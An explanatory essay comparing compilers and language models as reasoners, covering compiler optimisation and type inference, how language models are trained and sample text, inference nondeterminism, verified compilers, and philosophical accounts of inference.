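# Compilers and Language Models as Reasoners: What It Takes to Attribute Reasoning to a Machine

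## What compilers and language models do, and how they have been compared

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into another language while preserving what the code does. The other language is usually machine code, the instructions that a processor runs. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Both compilers and language models turn strings of symbols into other strings of symbols by computation alone. Hardly anyone says that compilers reason, but many people say that language models do, and many others deny it.

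Whether the difference in treatment is justified depends partly on what reasoning is, which philosophers disagree about, and partly on what the two machines do, which is easier to establish.

### One function through a compiler

Here is a small function in the programming language C:

```c
int f(int y) {
    int x = 2 * 3;
    if (x > 5)
        return y * 8;
    return 0;
}
```

The function takes a whole number `y`, sets `x` to 2 × 3, and returns `y` × 8 if `x` is greater than 5 and 0 otherwise. A person reading it will soon notice that `x` is always 6, so the function always returns `y` × 8. A good compiler likewise produces code that just multiplies `y` by 8.

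The compiler starts with a bare string of characters. Crafting Interpreters' *A Map of the Territory*, a textbook chapter on how programming languages work, lays out the usual stages. First comes scanning, which groups the characters into tokens, the "words" of the language: `int`, `x`, `=`, `2`, `*`, `3`, `;` and so on, 29 of them in this case. Spaces and line breaks drop out. Next comes parsing, which arranges the tokens into a tree that mirrors the grammar:

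```
function f, parameter y
    declare x
        *
            2
            3
    if
        >
            x
            5
        return
            *
                y
                8
    return
        0
```

(Many parsing techniques have a history that suits this subject. According to Crafting Interpreters, AI researchers devised them to get computers to handle human languages. Human languages proved too messy for them, and programming languages turned out to be a perfect fit.)

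The tree records which expressions sit inside which, but not what the names refer to. A further stage links the `x` in the test to the `x` that the second line declares, links `y` to the parameter, and checks that both have a type for which `>` and `*` make sense. The compiler then rewrites the tree into an intermediate representation, a form of the program that belongs neither to C nor to any particular processor. This saves work. Three source languages and three kinds of chip would otherwise need nine complete compilers. With a shared middle form, three front ends and three back ends are enough. For `f`, a simplified intermediate representation looks like this:

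```
entry:
    x    = mul 2, 3
    test = x > 5
    if test goto big, else goto small
big:
    r = mul y, 8
    return r
small:
    return 0
```

Compiler writers call each labelled chunk a basic block: control enters at the top and leaves at the bottom.

The compiler can now start to improve the program. Its general permission to do so comes from the C standard, the document that defines what C programs mean. In the draft text that Shape of Code reproduces, the standard defines C using an abstract machine that evaluates every expression as written. A real implementation may leave out part of the calculation if it "can deduce" that nothing uses the resulting value and that the omission loses no needed side effect, such as a change to a file. Our `f` writes no files and calls nothing else, so only the number it returns matters, and the compiler may produce that number by any method.

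Each optimisation pass has its own rules. LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit that the C compiler Clang uses, has a published list of its passes. This example needs only four rules.

In *constant folding*, the compiler calculates expressions that always have the same value and replaces them with the results. For example, `mul 2, 3` becomes 6. Clang often does this earlier than the order here suggests.

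*Constant propagation.* A pass called sparse conditional constant propagation carries the 6 forward. It initially treats every value as constant and every basic block as dead, meaning never reached, and revises this only where the code requires it. Starting from `entry`, it substitutes 6 for `x`, evaluates 6 > 5 as true, and marks `big` as reachable. It never marks `small`, so it replaces the conditional jump with a plain jump to `big`. In the list, LLVM's developers write that the pass "proves conditional branches to be unconditional".

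*Removal of unreachable code.* Another pass deletes any basic block that no jump leads to, so `small` goes, and `return 0` with it. The same pass merges `big` into `entry`, since each is now the other's only neighbour. Nothing uses `x` or `test` any more, so the compiler drops them too, which is just the case that the standard's sentence about unused values covers. What remains is this:

```
entry:
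    r = mul y, 8
    return r
```

*Multiplication by a power of two.* LLVM's pass for combining instructions turns a multiplication by a constant power of two into a left shift, which moves the binary digits of a number to the left and fills the gap with zeros. The number 5 is 101 in binary. Shift it three places and you have 101000, which is 40. The rule is safe because of how LLVM defines the shift. Debian's *shl.ll*, a test file for the instruction, gives the definition: shifting $a$ by $k$ places yields

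$$a \times 2^k \bmod 2^n,$$

where $n$ is the width of the result in bits. For `f`, $k$ is 3 and $n$ is normally 32, so the shift yields $8y \bmod 2^{32}$. LLVM's 32-bit multiplication also keeps only the lowest 32 digits of the product, so the two instructions agree for every `y`. The body of the function is now `shl y, 3` and a return.

Last comes code generation, where the back end picks instructions for a real chip. The shift may not survive this. Godbolt (2025), in *Multiplying with a constant*, looked at what compilers emit for x86 processors, the family in most PCs. They lean heavily on `lea`, an instruction that can add and can multiply by 1, 2, 4 or 8 at the same time, and among the constants Godbolt tried, a plain shift first appeared at 16. For `f` the likely result is

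```
lea eax, [rdi*8]
ret
```

where `rdi` holds the argument and `eax` the answer. Which instruction counts as cheap depends on the chip. Godbolt also tried to outdo the compiler by writing a multiplication by 522 as the sum of three shifts (512 + 8 + 2). The compiler turned the sum back into a single multiplication, because that is faster on modern x86 processors. With its settings wound back to the old Pentium, it used shifts and adds.

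Compilers have used tricks like these for about seventy years. *A history of compilers* (Sestoft, 2014) recounts that when the computing pioneer Grace Hopper defined "compiler" in a 1954 glossary, she meant a program that collected ready-made subroutines and pasted them together. Three years later, the first Fortran compiler already folded constants and used "reduction in strength", the general name for replacing a slow operation with a faster one. Compiler writers describe such work with words like "prove" and "deduce", but few people have concluded that the programs reason.

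### How a language model produces text

Language models also begin with tokens, though the word means something different here. A model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of words and fragments of words, and have nothing to do with grammar. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe what happens next. The network maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. Their example is "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "class". At the top of the stack the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

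$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

the probability that token $t_i$ comes next, given all the tokens so far. One run from bottom to top is a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass goes through the same number of stages for a hard question as for an easy one.

A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. A separate procedure, called sampling, then picks the token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. The procedure adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. How much the randomness in sampling matters to the comparison with compilers is disputed.

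If someone gives a model the C function above and asks what `f(5)` returns, the model might answer "40" straight away. It might also write first that `x` is 6, that 6 is greater than 5, and that the function therefore returns 5 × 8, before answering "40". The text between the question and the answer is called a chain of thought. Here it would follow the compiler's passes quite closely, folding the constant, resolving the branch and then handling the multiplication. The model would do this without hand-written rules like those LLVM's developers wrote for each of the compiler's steps.

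What the model has instead is weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its vectors. Training sets them. In the first phase, pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, and predicts each token from those before it. The quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that in fact came next. An algorithm nudges the weights, again and again, in whatever direction lowers $L$. The text includes proofs, worked exercises, legal arguments and people on forums explaining to each other why their code does not run. A great deal of it is human reasoning that somebody wrote down.

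Pretraining alone produces what Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To fix this, developers first train the model on examples of prompts with good responses, then adjust it towards responses that human judges rank highly.

The most advanced models are also trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to produce a chain of thought before they answer. In outline, the model generates many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that has to pass tests. A checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights to make the token choices in the successful ones more probable. Nobody has to supply the intermediate steps, because training favours ways of setting out a calculation that tend to lead to right answers.

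Millière and Buckner report that models with this training consistently beat ordinary ones on reasoning tasks. There is also a mathematical reason why writing out steps should help. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before, and a single pass through the model has a limited number of layers in which to do those steps. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a long chain of thought gives the computation more stages. Theorists have shown that this enlarges the class of problems a model can solve.

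### The model as a compiler for English

Programmers often compare language models to compilers, usually without a philosophical point in mind. Using one can feel like using the other, because in both cases you describe a program and get a program back.

*LLMs are compilers*, a blog post from early 2023, argues that a language model translates English into a high-level language much as a C++ compiler translates a high-level language into assembly, a readable form of machine code. Good compilers made the skill of writing assembly irrelevant, and the post predicts that language models will do the same to writing C++ or Python once they are reliable enough. Its evidence is now dated. The coding assistant Copilot solved half of a set of introductory programming problems from their descriptions alone, and 60% of the remainder after someone reworded the descriptions, for a total of about 80%. The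 post's more telling observation is that when the generated code was wrong, developers tended to tweak the prompt or start again rather than debug the code, which is roughly how they already treated assembly.

The same blog's follow-up, *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs*, discusses the objection that compilers are deterministic and, bugs aside, correct, while models are probabilistic and sometimes wrong. One remedy it reports is to give the model the error messages and failed tests and have it try again. It also lists other metaphors, including the model as a pair programmer and as a search engine, none of which fits perfectly.

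Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, instead finds the weak point in how faults are fixed. The major compilers all have bugs too, but when a user reports one, engineers can reliably find the faulty lines, repair them, and add a test that would catch the same fault if it came back. Nobody can do that with a fault in a model's weights.

In a more ambitious version of the engineering idea, the model replaces the compiler and turns source code directly into assembly. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) tested this and found that the models of the time had basic ability but a low rate of successful compilation, which improved with better prompts, larger models and reasoning methods. Those results are a year old, and success rates of this kind go out of date quickly. *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) argues that even a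 model that emulated a compiler perfectly would be a slow and expensive way to get the same result. A conventional compiler takes around 35 seconds of processor time on a MacBook Air to compile the Lua language, which is about 20,000 lines of C.

Much research looks for ways to divide the work between language models and compilers. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 159 studies that use language models in compilation. In some designs, the model only selects options, such as which optimisation passes to run and in what order, and the ordinary compiler changes the code. The program then stays valid as long as the model picks a valid option. In other designs, the model rewrites the code itself, and something else has to check the result.

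### The compiler as a test case for reasoning

The philosophical comparison uses the compiler as an example of a process that people do not call reasoning, even though it has many of the features they point to when they say that a model reasons. Whether a model could do a compiler's job, and at what price, does not matter for this comparison.

The compilation of `f` was complex. It took four optimisations for a six-line function, and industrial compilers run many more (the Scala compiler had 21 internal passes in 2013, by Sestoft's count). It was also correct and orderly. Each step used the result of an earlier one, and we can name the rule for each. The result matched what an attentive human reader would have concluded, that `f` multiplies by 8. Either this was reasoning, and the common opinion that compilers do not reason is wrong, or complexity, correctness and orderly steps are not enough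 for reasoning, in a compiler or in anything else.

Whether a language model works as well as a compiler and whether it reasons are separate questions. If engineers built a model that turned English into flawless code every time, it would be an excellent compiler for English, but we still wouldn't know whether it reasons. Eline's point about repairing bugs doesn't settle this either, since people reason even though nobody can find the faulty neuron behind a person's arithmetic mistake.

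Two arguments about language models draw on this material, and they reach opposite conclusions. The first is deflationary:

1. A compiler does not reason, although it transforms text correctly through many rule-governed steps.
2. A language model is like a compiler in every respect that is relevant to whether something reasons.
3. If two things are alike in every respect that is relevant to whether something reasons, then either both reason or neither does.
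4. Therefore a language model does not reason.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A defender of that premise will say that a language model, like a compiler, is a program that mechanically maps one string of symbols to another, and that it would run the same way if the symbols meant nothing to anybody. The defender then has to treat the obvious differences, such as learned weights in place of hand-written rules, as irrelevant.

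Some challenges to the claim that language models reason don't involve compilers. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that the definitions of reasoning that language researchers use do not fit how models are trained, process information and generate tokens. Højer treats a model as a Markov kernel, a fixed mapping from a limited stretch of preceding text to probabilities for the next token. On this view, outputs that look like reasoning correspond to statistical regularities.

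The second argument is inflationary:

1. Language models produce proofs, worked solutions and explanations of the kind that people produce by reasoning.
2. They acquired the ability to do so by training on a vast record of human reasoning.
3. A system that produces such outputs, and acquired the ability in such a way, reasons.
4. Therefore language models reason.

The third premise is the contentious one here, because it links what a system produces and where it came from to what the system is doing. Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend a related position in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They argue that large general-purpose models show that many reasoning tasks do not require a symbolic path from one stage of understanding to another, which is how philosophers have traditionally conceived of reasoning.

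Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives examples that support each side. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found that models did very well on a careful test of visual analogies by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the six premises is false. Someone convinced both that language models reason and that they resemble compilers in every way that matters can reject the first premise of the deflationary argument and say that compilers reason too.

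## Determinism, specifications and correctness guarantees

Programmers who reject the comparison between language models and compilers usually point out that compilers are deterministic. The same program, compiled with the same settings, gives the same machine code every time. They often add that a compiler preserves a program's meaning, while a model may not. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025), a post from the software security firm Trail of Bits, makes both objections. They are separate objections because a system can have either property without the other.

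### Getting the same output twice

A language model often gives different text for the same prompt even at a sampling temperature of zero, where it always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

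The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The usual GPU routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The resulting difference is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the effect is especially marked in models that write out a chain of thought, where it can change how accurate the answers are.

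When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Random sampling can also be repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, that computes its random draws from a number called a seed. The same prompt and seed give the same text at any temperature, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

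These fixes were incomplete. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM on two models, and on one model every configuration they tried produced some mismatches. Their own engine, which comes with machine-checked proofs, matched bit for bit in all 5,488 comparisons. They call a system deterministic if, under one fixed configuration, two requests with the same prompt and starting sampler state get identical scores and tokens at every position that both reach. They note that this does not ensure correctness, since a system could meet the definition while computing the wrong numbers every time.

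So whether a model is deterministic depends largely on what its operator will pay for. It is hard to see how that could settle whether the model reasons. Suppose a model solves a problem using random sampling, a seed of 42 and fixed-order arithmetic, and you think it reasoned. A second run with the same settings goes through the same states in the same order, so if the first run was reasoning, the second was too. Conversely, a compiler that chose at random between equally fast instructions would be nondeterministic, but nobody would think it closer to reasoning.

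### What a compiler has to preserve

Even a perfectly repeatable language model would lack a specification, which a compiler has. A specification states which outputs are right for which inputs, independently of the program that produces them. A compiler's specification is that it preserves the semantics, or meaning, of the program it compiles. Leroy works out what preserving semantics should mean in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

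The obvious definition is that the source program $S$ and the compiled program $T$ have exactly the same possible behaviours. That is too strict. C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates some expressions, and a compiler has to pick one. An optimiser may also delete a division by zero whose result nothing uses, so that the compiled program runs where the source program could have crashed. Leroy therefore relaxes the definition to

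$$S \text{ safe} \implies (\forall B,\; T \Downarrow B \implies S \Downarrow B),$$

where $T \Downarrow B$ means that $T$ can run with behaviour $B$, and $S$ is safe if none of its possible runs performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. If the source program is safe, then, everything the compiled program can do is something that the source language allows. "Behaviour" covers whether the program finishes and what input and output it performs along the way. Running time and memory use don't count.

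The function `f` from the previous section multiplies by 8, so the compiled version of `f(5)` has to return 40. For `f(300000000)`, the product is 2.4 billion, which is too big for a 32-bit signed integer. The compiled shift returns −1,894,967,296, which is not a compiler error because C leaves the result of signed overflow undefined.

The main example in the Trail of Bits post concerns the same kind of overflow. Three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, each translated a C function that returns `n + 1` into a Python function that returns `n + 1`. Python's integers can grow without limit, so for the largest C integer the Python function returns the next number up, while the C function has no defined result. The post concludes that the meaning changed and that none of the models caught it.

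This is a strange example for an argument about determinism, since three different models gave the same answer. It is also a doubtful example of lost meaning. The translation is correct by Leroy's definition, because it agrees with the C function wherever C defines a result, and the definition allows any result elsewhere. It would be incorrect under a stricter specification, such as the one used by CompCert, the compiler that Leroy's paper is about. In CompCert's version of C, an overflowing sum wraps round to a negative number, which doesn't happen in the Python function. The post makes a stronger point when it observes that the C programmer may have been relying on how one particular compiler handled overflow. No translator, including a conventional compiler, could learn that from the code alone.

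### Proving that a compiler is correct

Proofs that compilers preserve meaning go back to the 1960s. The first covered only arithmetic expressions. *Correctness of a Compiler for Algol-like Programs* (Kaplan, 1967) covered whole programs in a small language with assignments, conditions, jumps and no arithmetic except addition. The target was an imaginary machine with eight kinds of instruction.

Kaplan first defined what programs in the source and target languages do by writing an interpreter for each language that specifies how every step changes the stored values. Kaplan then proved that if a source program and its compiled version start with the same values in their variables, either both finish with the same values or neither finishes. The proof starts with expressions. To compile `a + b`, the compiler emits instructions that work out `b`, store it in a temporary location, work out `a`,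 and add the stored value. If the instructions for `a` and `b` are each correct, the sum is also correct as long as working out `a` never overwrites the stored value. The compiler prevents that by letting the instructions for `a` use only higher-numbered temporary locations. A similar argument shows that each statement and its compiled instructions change the variables in the same way, and an induction extends this to the whole run.

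CompCert applies the method to nearly all of C. Its verified core has 15 passes. The CompCert manual describes a separate proof for each pass, and together these proofs give the theorem for the whole chain. The full proof would take hundreds of pages on paper, and no mathematician would want to check it, so a program called Rocq does. The proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimisation. They leave out some parts, including the early simplification of the source text and the final assembling and linking. Some stages have no mathematical specification, so there is no theorem to prove about them.

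### Compilers with bugs in them

Few people use verified compilers. To find out how good the ordinary ones are, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if several compilers handle it and one result differs from the rest, that compiler is probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Here is one program that caused trouble:

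```c
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

`foo` should return 0, since 1 is not greater than 255. The version of the GCC compiler that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux was deterministic, but it wrongly made `foo` return 1 at every optimisation level.

Csmith also found errors in CompCert, but all of them were outside the parts that the proofs covered. Six were in the unverified front end, and two more arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes in about six years of processor time, though it found bugs in those passes in every other compiler it tested.

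Programmers, then, trust ordinary compilers without a guarantee of correctness. Eline, who argues that engineers can locate and repair a compiler's faults but not a model's, calls production compilers "artifacts of a software community". The response to the bugs Csmith found fits that description. LLVM's developers fixed many of them within hours, and CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover more of the front end in response to the bugs found there.

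In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Threads run in an unpredictable order and caches hit or miss depending on what else the machine is doing, yet the programs that depend on them work. Programmers can treat models the same way, by writing detailed specifications and testing the output against them.

This correctly answers the complaint about determinism, but it relies heavily on the tests. A cache must return the same value whether it hits or misses, so there is a standard to check it against. In a case from the Trail of Bits post, a developer ran Vendetect, the firm's tool for detecting copied code, and it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function and submitted a rewrite. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the unit tests failed. The real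 cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation. The tests exposed the bad repair, as Haldar would hope, but anyone who had checked only for the crash would have accepted it.

### English as a source language

Tests and proofs both require someone to have decided what the program should do, and a request in English often leaves that open. "Fix the authentication bug" doesn't specify which behaviour is the bug or what must stay the same. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in the late 1970s, argues that formal notation is a privilege rather than a burden, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. Programming in English would make the machine's job much harder, and Dijkstra doubted that it would make the programmer's any easier.

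In *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, Haldar accepts this for operating systems and compilers but not for most applications. Nobody has a precise definition of a correct social media app. Product managers already write requirements in English, and teams discover what they want by building something and changing it.

Language models receive more ambiguous inputs than compilers do, but the ambiguity is in the request. A human contractor given the same sentence would also have to work out what the client meant, which is a fairly ordinary use of reasoning.

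### A model inside a compiler

Leroy describes how to turn an untrusted compiler into a verified one by adding a validator, a program that compares the source with the compiled code and accepts the code only if it can establish that the meaning is preserved. If the validator rejects the code, the system reports an error. Given a proof that the validator never accepts incorrect code, the compiler and validator together count as a verified compiler, however bad the untrusted compiler is.

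*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) treats a language model as an untrusted component. The programmer writes only constraints on the output. To get the largest number in a non-empty list, the programmer need only require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is greater.

A conventional translator turns the constraints into statements to prove in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model writes the executable code and the proofs, and Dafny checks them. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

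The model must also prove that the constraints leave it no choice of output:

$$\forall x, o_1, o_2:\; \mathit{pre}(x) \land q(x, o_1) \land q(x, o_2) \implies o_1 = o_2.$$

Here $\mathit{pre}(x)$ means that $x$ is a valid input, and $q(x, o)$ means that output $o$ meets the constraints for $x$. Without the constraint that the result is in the list, the outputs 3, 4 and 100 would all qualify for the list 3, 1. The formula would then be unprovable, and the program would not compile.

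Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 256 proof obligations for three test programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small language. Including a round of optimisation, Claude took 21 hours at an estimated $1,026, and GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes at $47. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds. Despite the difference in speed, the two models' programs must produce the same outputs, provided that Dafny and the rest of the checking software work properly.

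The programmer can still specify the wrong thing. For example, if they want a function that finds the largest number but write "smaller" instead of "greater" in the constraints, the verifier will accept a function that finds the smallest.

### Reliability without reasoning, and reasoning without reliability

Leroy's validator gives the same guarantee whether the untrusted part that produces the code is a language model, a human, or a program that emits random instructions until some sequence passes. This holds even though the human reasons and the random generator does not. Leroy also points out that a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified, since it never produces wrong code.

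People reason without a guarantee of correctness. *AI Won't Eat Compilers* observes that even the smartest person you know would be a terrible compiler, because compiling demands an error rate well below one in a billion. Nobody concludes from this that such a person can't reason.

When a model's answer changes because other people sent requests to the same server, something other than reasons changed it. A sceptic might count this unreliability as evidence that the model doesn't reason. But tiredness changes people's answers too, and we conclude only that they reason imperfectly. The deflationary argument's second premise is that models resemble compilers in every respect relevant to reasoning. These differences between models and compilers are real, but they don't refute that premise because they aren't relevant to reasoning.

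Specifications and correctness guarantees matter a great deal for deciding when to use an output without inspecting it. C programmers rarely read the machine code they run, because the language defines what that code should do and the compiler has either a proof or years of testing and repair to support it. Trail of Bits recommends treating a model's code like that of a junior developer who has never seen the project before, which means reviewing and testing all of it. With Djinnlang, the programmer can skip the generated code but has to read the specification closely. Even then, the programmer can trust the code only for what the specification covers. Neither CompCert's theorem nor Djinnlang's constraints cover running time, so a verified password checker could always answer correctly and still leak the password through how long it takes to reply.

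## Inference: what makes a step count as reasoning

Whether something reasons might depend on its individual steps rather than on repeatability or guaranteed correctness. Philosophers call a step of reasoning an inference, in which you come to believe something on the basis of other things you believe. They disagree about what distinguishes an inference from one state merely causing another.

Compiler writers also use the word "inference." Many compilers perform *type inference*, whose steps match those of a logical proof line by line. This makes it the hard case for anyone who is sure that compilers don't reason.

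### A proof inside a compiler

A type is a label for a kind of value, such as `int` for whole numbers or `string` for text. A function that takes text and returns a whole number has the type `string → int`. C programmers have to write most types out, as in `int f(int y)`. The compiler for OCaml, another programming language, works them out from how the program uses each name. Take this function:

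```ocaml
let compose g h x = g (h x)
```

`compose g h x` applies `h` to `x` and then applies `g` to the result. If `h` counts the letters in a word and `g` doubles a number, `compose g h "tree"` is 8.

The line contains no types, so the compiler starts with placeholders. Say that `x` has type $a$. The program applies `h` to `x`, so `h` must be a function that accepts an $a$. Its result could be anything so far, so the result gets a new placeholder, $b$, and `h` has type $a \to b$. The program then applies `g` to that result, so `g` must accept a $b$ and return something, say a $c$. Put together, this gives

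$$\texttt{compose} : (b \to c) \to (a \to b) \to a \to c.$$

This type describes a function that takes a function from $b$ to $c$, a function from $a$ to $b$, and a value of type $a$, and returns a value of type $c$. Nothing in the code ties the three letters to particular types, so the compiler leaves them open. It has also found that `h` must return the type that `g` accepts, a restriction nobody wrote down.

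The compiler used one rule twice:

$$\frac{e_1 : S \to T \qquad e_2 : S}{e_1\; e_2 : T}$$

If $e_1$ is a function from $S$ to $T$, and $e_2$ is an $S$, then applying $e_1$ to $e_2$ gives a $T$. Now cross out the program expressions and read the arrow as "if … then". What remains is "if S then T; S; therefore T", the rule that logicians call modus ponens. The rule for building functions turns into another familiar one, conditional proof: if you can derive $T$ by assuming $S$, you may conclude "if S then T". With the program crossed out, the whole derivation looks like this:

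```
1. b → c                            assumption (g)
2. a → b                            assumption (h)
3. a                                assumption (x)
4. b                                from 2 and 3, modus ponens
5. c                                from 1 and 4, modus ponens
6. a → c                            drop assumption 3
7. (a → b) → (a → c)                drop assumption 2
8. (b → c) → ((a → b) → (a → c))    drop assumption 1
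```

Let $a$ be "it rained last night", $b$ "the streets are wet" and $c$ "the streets are slippery". Lines 1 to 5 are then an ordinary argument that the streets are slippery. The match between programs and proofs is general. Logicians call it the Curry–Howard correspondence, and it holds for every program in a simple typed language. (OCaml as a whole is looser, since a function that loops for ever can have a type that matches an invalid formula.)

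If a logic student wrote these eight lines, we would say that the student had reasoned. The compiler had less to do than the student, who would also have had to find the steps. The programmer had already chosen what to apply to what by writing `g (h x)`, and the compiler only worked out which formulas make those steps valid. But a student who fills in the missing formulas in somebody else's proof is reasoning too.

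### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) gives the most demanding account. In its example, you remember that it rained last night, you know that if it rained then the streets are wet, and you conclude that they are wet. For this to be an inference, Boghossian argues, the earlier thoughts must do more than cause the later one. When a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", this may cause him, directly and every time, to think of all the suffering in the world, but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

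He lacks any view that the one thought supports the other. Boghossian therefore proposes the *taking condition*: to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. The premises need not actually support the conclusion, so bad reasoning can still count as reasoning.

The motive for the condition is that reasoning is something people do, with the aim of finding out what follows from what they believe. Boghossian thinks the condition also explains two puzzling facts. The first is that a mathematician should be upset to hear that an argument isn't deductively valid, while a scientist may not mind, because the two took their premises to give different kinds of support. The second is that nobody seems able to infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. Without the proof in between,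 an ordinary person can't take the axioms to support the theorem.

It is hard to say what taking is. Treating it as a further belief, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion, leads to the regress Lewis Carroll described in 1895. In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds this belief as another premise. The Tortoise accepts the addition, then asks for a premise linking the enlarged set to the conclusion, and so on without end.

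The same thing happens in OCaml. The following function has the type $(a \to b) \to a \to b$, which is modus ponens written out as a formula:

```ocaml
let apply h x = h x
```

Getting a $b$ by writing `h x` takes one use of the application rule. Writing `apply h x` instead, which adds modus ponens as a premise, takes two, because the compiler has to apply `apply` to `h` and then apply the result to `x`. `apply (apply h) x` takes three. Each premise added to justify the step requires another step. The compiler can derive anything only because the rule is also code that runs.

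Boghossian can't use that solution, because he wants the taking to be the thinker's own. He tries treating the extra belief as background rather than as a premise, but the two differ in that the conclusion rests on a premise, and that relation is what he set out to explain. Taking also can't be too sophisticated, because a child playing hide-and-seek can see a friend's bicycle against a tree and work out that the friend isn't behind it, probably without having the concept of one proposition following from another.

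Explaining inference as rule-following looks more promising, because someone who answers every email at once as a matter of policy treats an email's arrival as a reason to reply. But the explanation is circular if following the policy means knowing what it requires, noticing that an email has come, and concluding that one must answer, since drawing that conclusion is already an inference. Boghossian ends up inclined to accept that rule-following cannot be analysed further.

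Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, is more hopeful. He now argues that the most basic takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true the conclusion is too, so no inference has to produce them. They don't need an inference to take effect either, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left simply hits one. The example seems risky for Boghossian, because if a general intention can control a stroke with no step in between, a rule of inference might lead someone from premises to conclusion in the same way, without any taking.

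Several philosophers would drop the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees that automatic processes below the level of the person can't satisfy it, and concludes that we should abandon it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we have gained by inference. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, objects that people regularly infer things without representing what they are responding to or why. Shea takes a middle course in *Metacognition of inferential transitions*, where a feeling that the conclusion follows plays the role Boghossian gave to taking.

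The OCaml compiler fails the taking condition, and storing more records wouldn't change that. Developers could make the compiler store a note that line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, but the note would be one more representation, and by Carroll's argument something would still have to get from the note to line 4. Boghossian's own reason, in the 2018 paper, is that we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning; at best we hold their designers, builders or users responsible. This fits how programmers complain to a type checker's developers when it accepts a program that it should have rejected.

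However, Boghossian stipulates that he means inference for which we can hold a thinker responsible, because that is the kind that matters when we judge how rationally someone manages their beliefs. The same test excludes nonhuman animals and the human visual system. He allows that a looser notion may well capture what people are tempted to call inference in animals and machines. So one could accept the taking condition for people and still think that compilers infer in the looser sense.

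### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, defend a notion of that looser kind, though they designed it for minds. They think Boghossian's focus on conscious reasoning leaves out much of the inference people do. In one of their examples, a student named Marcus goes through brutal hazing to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than another student likes a similar fraternity he joined without hazing. If Marcus merely associated the fraternity with his misery, he should have liked it less. The usual explanation is that he believes he isn't stupid, and that he would be stupid to suffer for a mediocre club, so he unconsciously concludes that the club is excellent.

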